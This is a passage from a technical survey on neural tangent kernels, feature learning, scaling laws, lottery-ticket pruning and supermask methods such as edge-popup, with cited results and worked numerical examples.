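In the nine-weight network of the first section, the input (1, 2) gave hidden values (0, 1.5, 1), and the readout weights were (1, −0.5, 2). Raising a readout weight by a small amount changes the output by that amount times the hidden value, so the readout slopes are 0, 1.5 and 1. The slope for a hidden weight is its input times the unit's readout weight, or zero if the ReLU is off. This gives (0, 0) for the first unit, (−0.5, −1) for the second and (2, 4) for the third. The nine slopes act as fixed random features of the input, and the changes in the nine weights act as their readout.

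The neural tangent kernel (NTK; Jacot and colleagues, 2018) measures how similar two inputs are. For each weight, it multiplies the slopes of the network's output with respect to that weight at the two inputs, then adds up the products. As a network with the usual theoretical scaling gets wider, each weight has to move less to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, the slopes don't change during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that a sufficiently wide trained ReLU network makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method with the NTK.

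Arora and colleagues also worked out how to compute this kernel exactly for convolutional networks. An 11-layer version reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. This was 10 points better than any other fixed kernel of its kind at the time, and only five or six points worse than ordinary finite networks of the same design trained without batch normalization (which rescales hidden values during training) or data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). The kernel was more than 20 points behind the best-regularized deep networks of that period. They also found that random features from networks of practical width did much worse than the exact kernel, so 77% is a generous estimate for a fixed random network of this kind.

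### What one gradient step changes

Feature learning can begin at the first training step. Suppose the target is v·x and the inputs are normally distributed. Multiplying each training input by its correct answer and averaging the results gives an estimate of v. With d = 10,000 and 40,000 examples, this estimate has an overlap of about 0.89 with v. Adding it to a random unit of length 1 raises the unit's overlap with v from around 0.01 to about 0.67.

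The first gradient step moves the weights of every hidden unit along nearly the same direction. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the update to the hidden weights is close to a single column times a single row. The shared direction is the sum of the inputs weighted by their correct answers, and each unit's own readout weight determines how far it moves and with which sign.

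Ba and colleagues study the case where the numbers of examples, units and input dimensions grow in proportion. In this case, a readout on fixed random features can't do better than the best linear model on the raw inputs. After one small gradient step on the hidden layer, a readout fitted to new data does better than one on the initial random features, but it still can't beat the linear model. It can do so for some nonlinear targets if the step is large enough to change each unit's weight vector by an amount comparable to the vector's initial length.

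*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies polynomials of degree p that depend on only r hidden directions out of d. Its algorithm subtracts the best linear fit from the answers, takes one gradient step on the hidden weights and then trains only the readout. This takes about d²r + dr^p examples, while kernel methods with fixed features need about d^p. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 6, that is 26,400 examples compared with a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

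This works only if every relevant direction appears in the target's average curvature. The polynomial z³ − 3z, where z = v·x, has zero average slope and zero average curvature, so the step gets almost no information about the direction v. For some polynomials like this, Damian and colleagues estimate that gradient methods need at least about d^(p/2) examples.

Their result on transfer is more relevant to general-purpose models. Once the hidden layer has learned the r directions, a new polynomial task that uses the same directions requires only a new readout and about r^p examples (64 in the example above), however large d is. Fixed random features can also serve several tasks, but the examples from one task don't reduce the number needed for the next.

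### How error falls with size and data

The CIFAR-10 comparison used only one data set size. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, varied the size and found realistic cases where the error of ordinary networks falls as a steeper power of the number of examples than the error of their NTKs. Letting the kernel learn from a fixed number of examples first didn't remove this difference in exponents. A gap of a few points on a small data set can therefore be much larger, in relative terms, on a big one.

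Theory explains the power laws for fixed features fairly well. The target can be split into components, ranked from easiest to hardest to learn with those features. If the target's squared strength on component k falls like k^−(1+s), a model that has learned the first K components has an error proportional to K^−s. The number of units and the number of examples both limit K, so adding more of only one eventually stops helping. With s = 0.5, a hundred times as many of both reduces the error tenfold.

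*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) extends laws of this kind to a student random-feature model trained on the predictions of a teacher random-feature model. The student can improve faster with scale than its teacher, so the exponent depends on the training procedure as well as on the features. But the features still determine how the components rank before training begins, and the error falls slowly if much of the target lies in low-ranked components.

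Learned features can change the ranking. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive laws for two networks simple enough to analyze. In one, each of the d inputs is multiplied by two trained weights in turn, and the network adds up the results. The target is a linear function plus noise, with coefficients that shrink as i^−γ. If the inner weights are instead fixed at random values of 1 or −1, ridge regression on n examples can recover at most n/d of the signal on average, so with 1,000 examples and 10,000 inputs it misses at least 90%.

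Training both layers with a penalty on large weights pushes most of the products toward zero and keeps the large ones. With a suitable penalty, the error then falls like n^(−1 + 1/(2γ)), up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 1 this is 1/√n, or about 3% at n = 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. A network with squared units, which has to find directions as well as select inputs, follows the same law with n/d in place of n. If the penalty is too weak, both networks start to fit the noise and their errors rise again. Defilippis and colleagues cannot prove all of the derivation, but simulations agree with it closely.

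*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) shows that when the target is a wide network, the number of examples limits how many of its hidden features even the best possible learner can learn. When the number of examples is proportional to d² and the target relies on all its features about equally, the best achievable error doesn't shrink as d grows. The error can shrink like 1/d if a few features dominate, so learning features helps most in that case.

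### When the gap is small

If fixed features are so limited, it is odd that they do nearly as well as trained networks on some image tasks. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by dropping the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along those directions as along the others. For fixed features, the number of units or examples then depends on an effective dimension,

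d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

which replaces d in the limits above. The table uses the sizes from their simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The last two columns are orders of magnitude, without constants.

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Random units for a quadratic | Random units for a cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 billion |
| 16 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,000 |
| 64 or more | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

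In the last row, the data already reveal the directions that matter, so feature learning adds little, and random units that are impractical in the first row become practical.

Photographs are closer to the last row. Most of their variation, and most of what identifies the object, is in broad patches of light and dark. To test this, Ghorbani and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. They compared a trained network of 4,096 units with a readout on 321,126 random units, which has about the same number of trained weights. The two had comparable accuracy on the original pictures. Adding noise to the fine detail in both training and test pictures made the inputs vary more equally in all directions, and the random features then got worse much faster than the trained network. The same happened to the NTK when the researchers replaced the broad patterns with noise,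 both on Fashion-MNIST and with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

The target's shape along the relevant directions also matters. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of random units needed, based on how steep the target can be. A gently varying target is mostly low-degree, so it needs few units for moderate accuracy. Yehudai and Shamir's neuron, by contrast, is very steep, with a slope of d³.

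A target can also be hard because it applies one function to the output of another. Sun and Gilbert (2018) prove in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that such compositions can be much harder for random ReLU units to approximate than either function alone. In their experiments on a target of this type, trained three-layer networks did better than both random features and trained two-layer networks. Some of the random features' shortfall on that target comes from having a single hidden layer, and would remain even if that layer were trained.

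## What do lottery tickets say about a network's starting weights?

A random layer may contain very few units that suit a task, but a random network contains an enormous number of subnetworks. A network with 266,000 weights has 2^266,000, one for every possible mask. Perhaps a few of these subnetworks start with weights that suit the task unusually well.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training) at step j, with test accuracy a. The hypothesis states that some mask keeps only a small fraction of the starting weights, and that training this subnetwork from those weights takes at most j steps to reach an accuracy of at least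 a.

Training a lottery ticket with gradient descent changes every surviving weight, so a trained ticket is not a fixed random network. The lottery ticket hypothesis is about how easy the starting weights are to train, and a ticket may be useless before training.

### Train, prune, reset, repeat

Frankle and Carbin found tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random starting weights and save a copy.
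2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the survivors to their saved starting values.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network.

For example, a weight that starts at 0.05 and ends at −0.8 is kept and reset to 0.05, while one that starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.02 is permanently set to zero. The mask therefore depends on each weight's value after training. After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen.

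The first test used LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights and two hidden layers, on the MNIST digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. One with 13.5% was more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate, and one with 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, learned as fast as the full network and was as accurate. The gains were larger in three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the best tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast and were up to 3.5 points more accurate. Pruning in one step also produced tickets, but they had to keep more weights.

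As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random values for the surviving weights. On MNIST, these networks became less accurate than the full network when 21% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets didn't until only 2.9% remained. At 21%, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn network and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask alone therefore didn't explain the tickets' success.

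Liu, Sun and colleagues reported in 2019 that pruned networks did just as well with redrawn starting weights as with the original ones. They had pruned VGG-19, a convolutional network with 20 million weights, by up to 80%. Frankle and Carbin got the same result at that level, but found that the original values mattered after heavier pruning, down to 1.5% of the weights. VGG-19 still has four million weights after 80% pruning, which may be enough to learn well from either set of starting values.

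Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights move further during training than the other weights do, so they don't start unusually close to their final values. Some of this difference is built into the pruning method, because a weight that starts near zero has to move a long way to avoid being pruned.

### Larger networks need some training first

The recipe was sensitive to the learning rate from the beginning. At the usual rate, it found no tickets in VGG-19 or in ResNet-18, a deeper network with shortcuts between layers. Raising the rate gradually at the start of training fixed this for VGG-19, but ResNet-18 also needed a lower rate.

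*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested standard networks, including two on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The middle columns of the table give test accuracy after training, with each network heavily pruned to a single level. The last column shows roughly how long the full network had to train before its weights were a good starting point for the ticket.

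| Network and data | Full network | Reset to the very start | Random mask | Same mask, redrawn weights | Training needed before the reset point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.5% | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 5.5% |
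| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 75.5% | 3.5% |

Only LeNet had a ticket with its starting weights. In the other four networks, the supposed tickets were two to three points worse than the full network and little or no better than the controls. But resetting the surviving weights to their values from early in training, instead of their starting values, produced subnetworks that matched the full network.

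Frankle and colleagues linked this to randomness in the order of the training examples. They trained two copies of the same subnetwork, each with a different order, then measured the error at points on the straight line between their final weights. If the error stays roughly level along this line, both copies are in the same valley of the loss. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test. In the larger networks, subnetworks passed it only after some training.

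This changes what we can conclude from the result about random weights, because by the fifth epoch ResNet-50 has seen millions of images and its weights are no longer random draws. Frankle and colleagues stopped using the term "winning ticket" for such networks, and Frankle's MIT thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, claims only that trainable subnetworks exist "from an early point in training".

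But network size may not be the whole explanation. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) successfully reset large networks all the way to their original random values by using a training method that passes the straight-line test from the start. Resetting to values from early in training is still common, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes it as giving more stable tickets, especially in deeper networks.

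### Signs matter more than sizes

Zhou and colleagues tested what makes a ticket's starting weights useful. When they redrew the surviving weights but kept each one's original sign, the networks still trained well. The networks trained well even when every surviving weight in a layer had the same size, so that only the signs differed.

A chain of two weights shows how a wrong sign can trap gradient descent. Let the output be b·max(0, a·x) and the target be x, for positive x. If both weights start at 0.5, they grow to 1 and the fit is perfect. If a starts at 0.5 and b at −0.5, gradient descent raises b toward zero but also lowers a, because a smaller a gives a smaller error while b is negative. If the steps are small, the two weights shrink toward zero at the same rate, and the output gets stuck at zero. In a full network, another unit with the right signs can fit the target, but a heavily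 pruned network may not have such a unit.

Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, likewise conclude that the correct signs are enough for training a sparse network from scratch, but methods that prune before training don't find them. Their method, Sign-In, rewrites the weights during training, which provably flips some signs. These flips complement those that happen when a full network is trained first, but a gap remains between training a sparse network from scratch and training the full network first.

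The mask also has to match the order of hidden units that the starting weights lead to. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so every solution has many equivalent copies with the units in different orders. A mask from one training run fits one of these orders, but a new random start may lead toward another. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) proposes that this is why masks fail on new starting weights, and rearranges the mask to match the new start so that sparse training works. If that is right, the redrawing control makes the original weights look more special than they are, because many other random starts would work with a suitably rearranged mask.

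### Choosing the mask before training

Iterative pruning saves no training, because it trains the network repeatedly, often fifteen times or more, to find the small network. Several methods try to choose the mask directly from the random weights instead. SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. GraSP tries to preserve the gradients that training will need. SynFlow uses no data and scores each weight by the strength of the paths from input to output that run through it.

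*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with removing the smallest starting weights and with pruning after training. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning and 93.1% for pruning after training. The best masks chosen before training therefore needed about six times as many weights as the one chosen after it. The gap was smaller on ResNet-18 with a reduced version of ImageNet, where SNIP could remove 89.3% of the weights and pruning after training could remove 96.5%. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the early methods kept full accuracy only at light levels of pruning, where random pruning did too.

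Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random places. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, and it also stayed the same when they gave the remaining weights new random starting values. The methods had therefore found a good number of weights to keep in each layer, but their choice of individual weights within a layer didn't help. GraSP did equally well when they kept the weights it rated worst.

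Removing the smallest random weights worked because of the share of weights it removed from each layer. Layers with more inputs per unit usually start with smaller weights, so they lose a larger share. When the starting weights had the same standard deviation in every layer, this method did no better than random pruning.

Masks chosen after training work less well if they are shuffled or the weights are redrawn, so they do contain information about particular weights. The early methods became more accurate, and more sensitive to these changes, when applied later in training, but they matched the full network only from nearly halfway through training, if at all. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) ran similar checks and found that methods for pruning before training hardly use the training data.

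If only the proportions matter, a random mask with good proportions should do just as well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with several rules for dividing the weights between layers, including one that prunes large layers more heavily than small ones. In ResNets with 20 or 32 layers, a random mask usually reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when removing only 10% or 20% of the weights. With 56 or 110 layers, it could remove 60% to 70% without reducing accuracy. On ImageNet, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 outperformed the full version, although the sparse networks trained for 100 epochs and the full ones for 90, which may explain some of the difference.

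None of these networks depended on lucky starting weights, because Liu and colleagues removed weights without examining them individually. Large networks can tolerate losing many weights at moderate levels of pruning, so evidence for special starting weights has to come from heavier pruning, where random masks fail.

### The information in a mask

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, offer a reason why good sparse masks are so hard to choose in advance. A mask that depends on the training data stores information about them, much as trained weights do. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they define a sparse network's effective number of parameters as

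p_eff = (number of weights kept) + I(mask; data)

The second term is the mutual information, which measures how many bits of information the mask contains about the data. It is zero if the mask doesn't depend on the data, and it can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify the mask.

If a network keeps 5% of its million weights, those weights contribute 50,000 to p_eff, and specifying which ones they are takes up to about 286,000 bits. A mask learned from the data could therefore bring p_eff to as much as 336,000, while a mask chosen without data leaves it at 50,000. At 1%, the kept weights contribute 10,000 and the mask up to 81,000, so the mask's maximum share grows as the network gets sparser.

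The theorem applies to networks that fit noisy training data more closely than they could without memorizing some of it. With n examples of d inputs each, and some conditions on how the inputs are distributed, such a network must have a maximum slope of at least order √(nd/p_eff). In the 5% example, this lower bound is about 2.6 times as high for the mask chosen without data. A steep network's answer can change sharply when its input changes slightly, which usually makes it less accurate on new examples.

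Even if someone found the best mask without training the full network, by testing every possible mask on the training data, that mask would contain a lot of information about the data.

Experiments on small networks fit the theory. Kumar and colleagues tested how well differently pruned networks could memorize noisy data, including random points with random labels and corrupted pictures of clothing. With the same number of weights, iteratively pruned networks memorized more than networks pruned before training.

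This is a good argument against choosing a very sparse mask without data. But the theorem constrains what a mask must contain and sets no minimum on the computation needed to find one, so it doesn't rule out a method that extracts enough information from the data with little computation. SNIP uses data before training, but evidently extracts little information from them. The theorem also doesn't cover large language models that are trained on each piece of text only once, since these don't fit their training data below the noise level. Kumar and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for these models, but it would need a different proof.

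### Does training only uncover what was already there?

A popular reading of the hypothesis goes much further than the experiments. The entry *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* on the discussion site LessWrong attributes most of a network's performance to subnetworks "already present at initialization that approximate the final policy". It describes training as strengthening these subnetworks and weakening the rest. Frankle and Carbin conjectured only that gradient descent finds and trains a subnetwork with good starting weights, and they stated that they hadn't tested this.

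The random units for exclusive-or worked this way, but that task had only two inputs. With many inputs, random units rarely point near a useful direction, and recognizing a dog takes many useful directions.

John Wentworth makes a similar objection in the post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. He finds it plausible that a random network contains simple edge detectors, but doubts that it contains anything that recognizes dogs, because the number of possible circuits grows so quickly with circuit size.

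Whether a random network already contains a particular circuit depends on what "contains" means. Some mask might turn part of the network into a dog detector, but before pruning, the same units also receive signals from the rest of the network and don't respond to dogs. Wentworth illustrates this with a network in which several connections join every pair of units, each with twice the weight of the one before. If the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, keeping only the 1 and the 4 gives a total of 5, and other choices give any whole number up to 15. Masks can build practically any circuit out of such a network, but it would be odd to say that the circuits were already there.

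Commenters on the post disagreed with where he drew the line. They argued that a weighted sum of several units could detect dogs, for instance, even if no single unit did, and that gradient descent could easily find that sum. This is a fair point, but it leaves open whether random units can be combined so easily for hard tasks.

The experiments give the strong reading little support. In the simple masking experiments of Zhou and colleagues, untrained networks did better than chance on MNIST but were much less accurate than a trained ticket, which reached 98%. In larger networks under standard training, the supposed tickets did no better when trained from their original weights than from new ones. A ticket's success alone also doesn't show that the full network used that subnetwork during its own training, since the ticket's weights may reach different values when it trains by itself.

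Maene and colleagues found evidence that tickets, when retrained, end up in the same regions of weight space as the full network they came from. They argue that existing tickets could not have been found without first training the full network, because the mask contains some information about where that training moved the weights. This fits the information argument well.

A weaker version has some support. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studied small networks in which the code for each learned feature could be identified. Tickets corresponded to places in the starting weights that were already near the final codes. But retraining often put a feature in a different row of the weight matrix, so a family of suitable places survived, and no particular subnetwork was necessary.

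Wentworth suggests thinking of the "tickets" in terms of the neural tangent kernel instead of subnetworks. The tickets are then all the functions a network can reach through small, approximately linear changes to its weights, and training finds a combination that fits the data. This describes very wide networks well, but choosing from a fixed set, whether of subnetworks or of linear changes, leaves out the feature learning that gives ordinary networks their advantage.

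### Have tickets made training cheaper?

Frankle and Carbin hoped that tickets would reduce the computation needed for training. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that this hasn't happened, although they consider the evidence for the hypothesis strong. Nobody has found a practical way to identify tickets in advance, and the original procedure is sensitive to training settings. Ordinary chips also gain little speed from zeros scattered through a weight matrix. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Frankle saying in 2023 that people shouldn't be working on lottery tickets as a research area, though he thought the work still had lessons for how to do science. They think the hypothesis was valuable for its contributions to other methods, such as storing weights at lower precision and fine-tuning only a few of them.

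*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) reports that tickets also exist in Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The tickets appeared regardless of model size, but got worse at very high sparsity.

Another way to train a sparse network is to change the mask during training, replacing weak connections with new ones. This lets the data influence the mask repeatedly. This approach can match pruning after training, but according to Frankle and colleagues, one such method needed five times the usual training time to do so.

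The choice of mask can matter much less once a network is pretrained. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, training a random subset of the weights is enough for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, provided the subset isn't too small. The weights outside the subset keep their pretrained values instead of being set to zero, so the model retains earlier learning that a sparse network starting from random weights doesn't have.

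## Can choosing which random weights to keep replace training them?

An ordinary lottery ticket is useful only after training, but some masks make a random network accurate without any training. Zhou and colleagues called these "supermasks". The first supermasks, described in the first section, kept the weights that full training made large without changing their sign. The best of these scored 80% on MNIST but only 24% on CIFAR-10. Also giving all the remaining weights in a layer the same size, so that only their signs were random, raised the best scores to 86% and 41%. This probably helped because some weights that training made large had started close to zero, where they contributed almost nothing.

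Zhou and colleagues then learned masks directly, without training the weights first. They gave each weight its own probability of staying in the network, adjusted these probabilities by gradient descent, and drew a new mask from them at every step. The best version used weights of equal magnitude and scaled them up to compensate for the missing ones, doubling them if half were gone. On these small networks, it did nearly as well as full training, scoring 98.0% on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for full training.

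Drawing masks at random makes the gradients noisy, though. A network with millions of weights almost never draws the same mask twice, even if the probabilities stay the same. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this randomness would limit the method's performance on larger networks, and designed an algorithm called edge-popup that doesn't draw masks at random.

### How edge-popup works

Edge-popup gives every weight a score and never changes the weight itself. In the forward pass, each layer uses only its highest-scoring weights, say the top 30%, and treats the others as zero.

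The backward pass needs a workaround. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the loss doesn't change either and its true slope is zero. Edge-popup therefore uses a "straight-through" estimate, which calculates the slopes as if the network multiplied each weight by its score instead of by 0 or 1. Every score then receives an update, including those of removed weights. For the weight w from unit u to unit v, with score s, the rule is

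s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here α is the learning rate, Z is the output of unit u, and I is the summed input to unit v. ∂L/∂I is how fast the loss L changes as that sum rises. The product Z·w is what the weight adds to the sum, or would add if the mask included it. The weight's score rises when this contribution would move the sum in the direction that lowers L.

We can try this on the readout of the small network in the first section. For the input (1, 2), the hidden values are (0, 1.5, 1) and the readout weights are (1, −0.5, 2), so the three weights contribute 0, −0.75 and 2. The right answer is 2. Suppose the scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the layer keeps two of its three weights.

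1. The layer keeps the first two weights. The output is −0.75 and the squared error is 7.56.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (−0.75 − 2) = −5.5, so a higher output would lower the loss.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each score changes by 0.55 times its weight's contribution. The first stays at 0.5, the second falls from 0.6 to 0.19, and the third rises from 0.4 to 1.5.
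4. The layer now keeps the first and third weights, and the output is exactly 2.

The third weight came back even though the forward pass hadn't used it. A real run takes many smaller steps and masks every layer at once.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that when such an update swaps one weight for another, the loss on the current batch of examples falls, provided the loss is smooth enough and the change is small. This explains why such a crude estimate of the slope can work, though it doesn't guarantee a good final mask.

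The update is also the weight multiplied by its usual gradient, much like SNIP's score in the previous section. But SNIP calculates its score once and ignores the sign, so a harmful weight can score as high as a helpful one. Edge-popup keeps the sign and adds up the updates over the whole run, as the mask changes.

### Width, share and weight distribution

On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues varied the share of weights that edge-popup keeps. Accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and worst when it kept very few or nearly all of them, since keeping them all leaves the original random network. They explain this by noting that there are more ways to choose half of the weights than any other share. The number of possible masks can't fully explain the results, because it is exactly the same for 30% and 70%, yet 30% did best on ImageNet.

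Wider networks came closer to matching full training, and a sufficiently wide network with six convolutional layers matched it while keeping half of its random weights. Widening helped even when the number of kept weights stayed the same. A wider network has more random weights to choose from.

The distribution of the random weights also matters a lot. Accuracy fell sharply when the standard deviation was smaller by a factor of √2, or when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. The mask also changes the scale of the signal. If a layer keeps a random 30% of its weights, the sum arriving at each unit has 30% of its usual variance, and multiplying the weights by √(1/0.3), or about 1.83, restores it. This correction made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but a considerable one on ImageNet.

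As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the best weights were "signed constants", which have the same size within a layer and random signs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with masks that keep 30% of the weights.

| Network | Weights kept | Mask on normal weights | Mask on signed constants | Full training of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.7% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
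| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.2% | 72.3% | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 68.0% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The best-known result is the 73.3% accuracy of Wide ResNet-50, because a fully trained ResNet-34 has the same accuracy with 21.8 million weights, slightly more than edge-popup kept. The score is impressive because edge-popup didn't change the value of any weight, including those in the first and last layers, or adjust the settings of batch normalization.

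However, the match compares only the weights the mask keeps with all the weights of the trained network. Edge-popup selected those 20.6 million weights from a random network of 69 million, and that larger network scores 4.8 points higher when fully trained. A fully trained ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, also does better. The match also depends on using signed constants as the random weights, since the mask scored more than five points lower with weights drawn from a normal distribution.

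The gap to full training was 7.5 points for ResNet-50 and 4.8 for its wide version, so it narrows with width. Ramanujan and colleagues expect larger random networks to improve further. That seems plausible, but two networks are weak evidence of how quickly the gap would close.

### Is this training under another name?

Choosing which random weights to keep can mostly replace training them, but it doesn't reduce the computation or memory needed. Edge-popup fits a score for each weight to labeled examples, for as many epochs as full training. Each step runs a forward and backward pass through the whole network, then ranks the scores. The search also has to keep every score in memory.

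A mask can also store a great deal of information about the training data, as the previous section explained for very sparse masks. One that keeps exactly half of a million weights takes about 999,990 bits to specify, or almost one bit per weight. If a mask keeps a share k of N weights, the number of bits is about

N × [−k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k)]

For k = 0.3, the bracket is 0.88, so the mask for Wide ResNet-50 can hold about 61 million bits. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, and a list of all their labels takes about 13 million bits, so the mask could hold that list more than four times over.

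Even so, the search needs surprisingly little freedom. Full training can give a weight any value. With signed constants, edge-popup can only set each weight to zero or keep its preassigned random value, yet it reaches 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for network architectures that work when every weight has the same value. These networks reached about 92% on MNIST, so the pattern of connections can account for much of the performance that people usually attribute to the weights.

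Masks also avoid the main weakness of random features. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 inputs and random weights of 1 or −1, and the useful direction also has entries of equal size and mixed signs. The cosine similarity between the two is typically about 0.1. About half of the unit's weights have the wrong sign, and removing them raises the similarity to 1/√2, or about 0.71. With 10,000 inputs, the similarity is typically only about 0.01, but removing the wrong-signed weights still raises it to about 0.71. A mask inside the hidden layers can thus align the units with directions that are useful for the task. This is feature learning, so the limits on fixed random features don't apply.

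Zhou and colleagues also pointed out that these networks can be stored compactly, because a random seed and a mask are enough to rebuild them. The mask for Wide ResNet-50 takes about 7.6 megabytes, while a trained ResNet-34 takes about 44 megabytes at two bytes per weight. But compressing the trained ResNet-34 to four bits per weight would reduce it to about 11 megabytes, though it might lose accuracy.

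### Redrawing the unused weights

Edge-popup can only choose among the weights drawn at initialization, so it needs a large random network. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization*, get more candidates from the same network by replacing weights that the mask has removed. On CIFAR-10, their method, IteRand, draws new random values for a tenth of the removed weights about once per epoch. The kept weights don't change, and a removed weight can return later with a better value. Replacing all the removed weights each time worked less well, as did replacing only 1% of them.

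IteRand was more accurate than edge-popup on CIFAR-10 across several widths of three convolutional networks. The advantage was large in narrow networks, which have the fewest weights to choose from, and with weights drawn from a uniform distribution, on which edge-popup performs poorly. IteRand was also better on ImageNet, where it took the lead early in the run. Chijiwa and colleagues support these results with a proof that redrawing weights enough times reduces how wide the random network must be.

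The improvement weakens the storage argument, because a single seed no longer reproduces the network. In the simplest scheme, rebuilding it takes a seed and a mask for every redraw. If the weights are signed constants, storing the mask and the sign of each kept weight would be easier. But with enough redraws, any connection can end up positive, negative or zero, so the signs are no longer accidental and the method comes close to ordinary training with only three allowed values per weight.

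Signed constants are also convenient for hardware because a unit can add and subtract its inputs, then multiply the total once by the weights' shared size, instead of multiplying every input separately. In 2021, James Diffenderfer and Bhavya Kailkhura pruned random networks to find accurate binary networks, whose weights take only two values.

### Letting the search decide how much to keep

Edge-popup needs someone to choose the share of weights in advance, and two methods from 2026 try to remove this requirement.

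Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, multiply each fixed weight by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate's value is a trained number μ plus random noise, cut off at 0 and 1. μ starts at 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so at first each gate is at least partly open in 84% of draws. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates, so keeping a weight lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than the added penalty. Because a gate can be partly open, its slope is usually not zero, so the method doesn't need the straight-through estimate. After training, the method removes the noise and keeps only the weights whose μ is above zero.

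With this method, a random Wide ResNet-50 scored 88% on CIFAR-10 after losing 90.5% of its weights, and a random ResNet-50 scored 83.1% after losing 91.5%. These masks are very sparse for networks with no trained weights, but the accuracy is less impressive, since the fully trained ResNet-20 in the previous section reached 91.7% on the same data.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum say that edge-popup also scores 88% with Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but removes only half of the weights. This comparison is hard to check because the original edge-popup paper reports results for that network on ImageNet, not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the gates reached 96% accuracy with 45% of the weights removed. Tsayag and Lindenbaum compare this with 85% for a variant of edge-popup, but the masks of Zhou and colleagues had reached 98.0% in 2019 on a network of the same shape. The gates may well find sparser masks than earlier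 methods, but these results don't show that those masks are more accurate.

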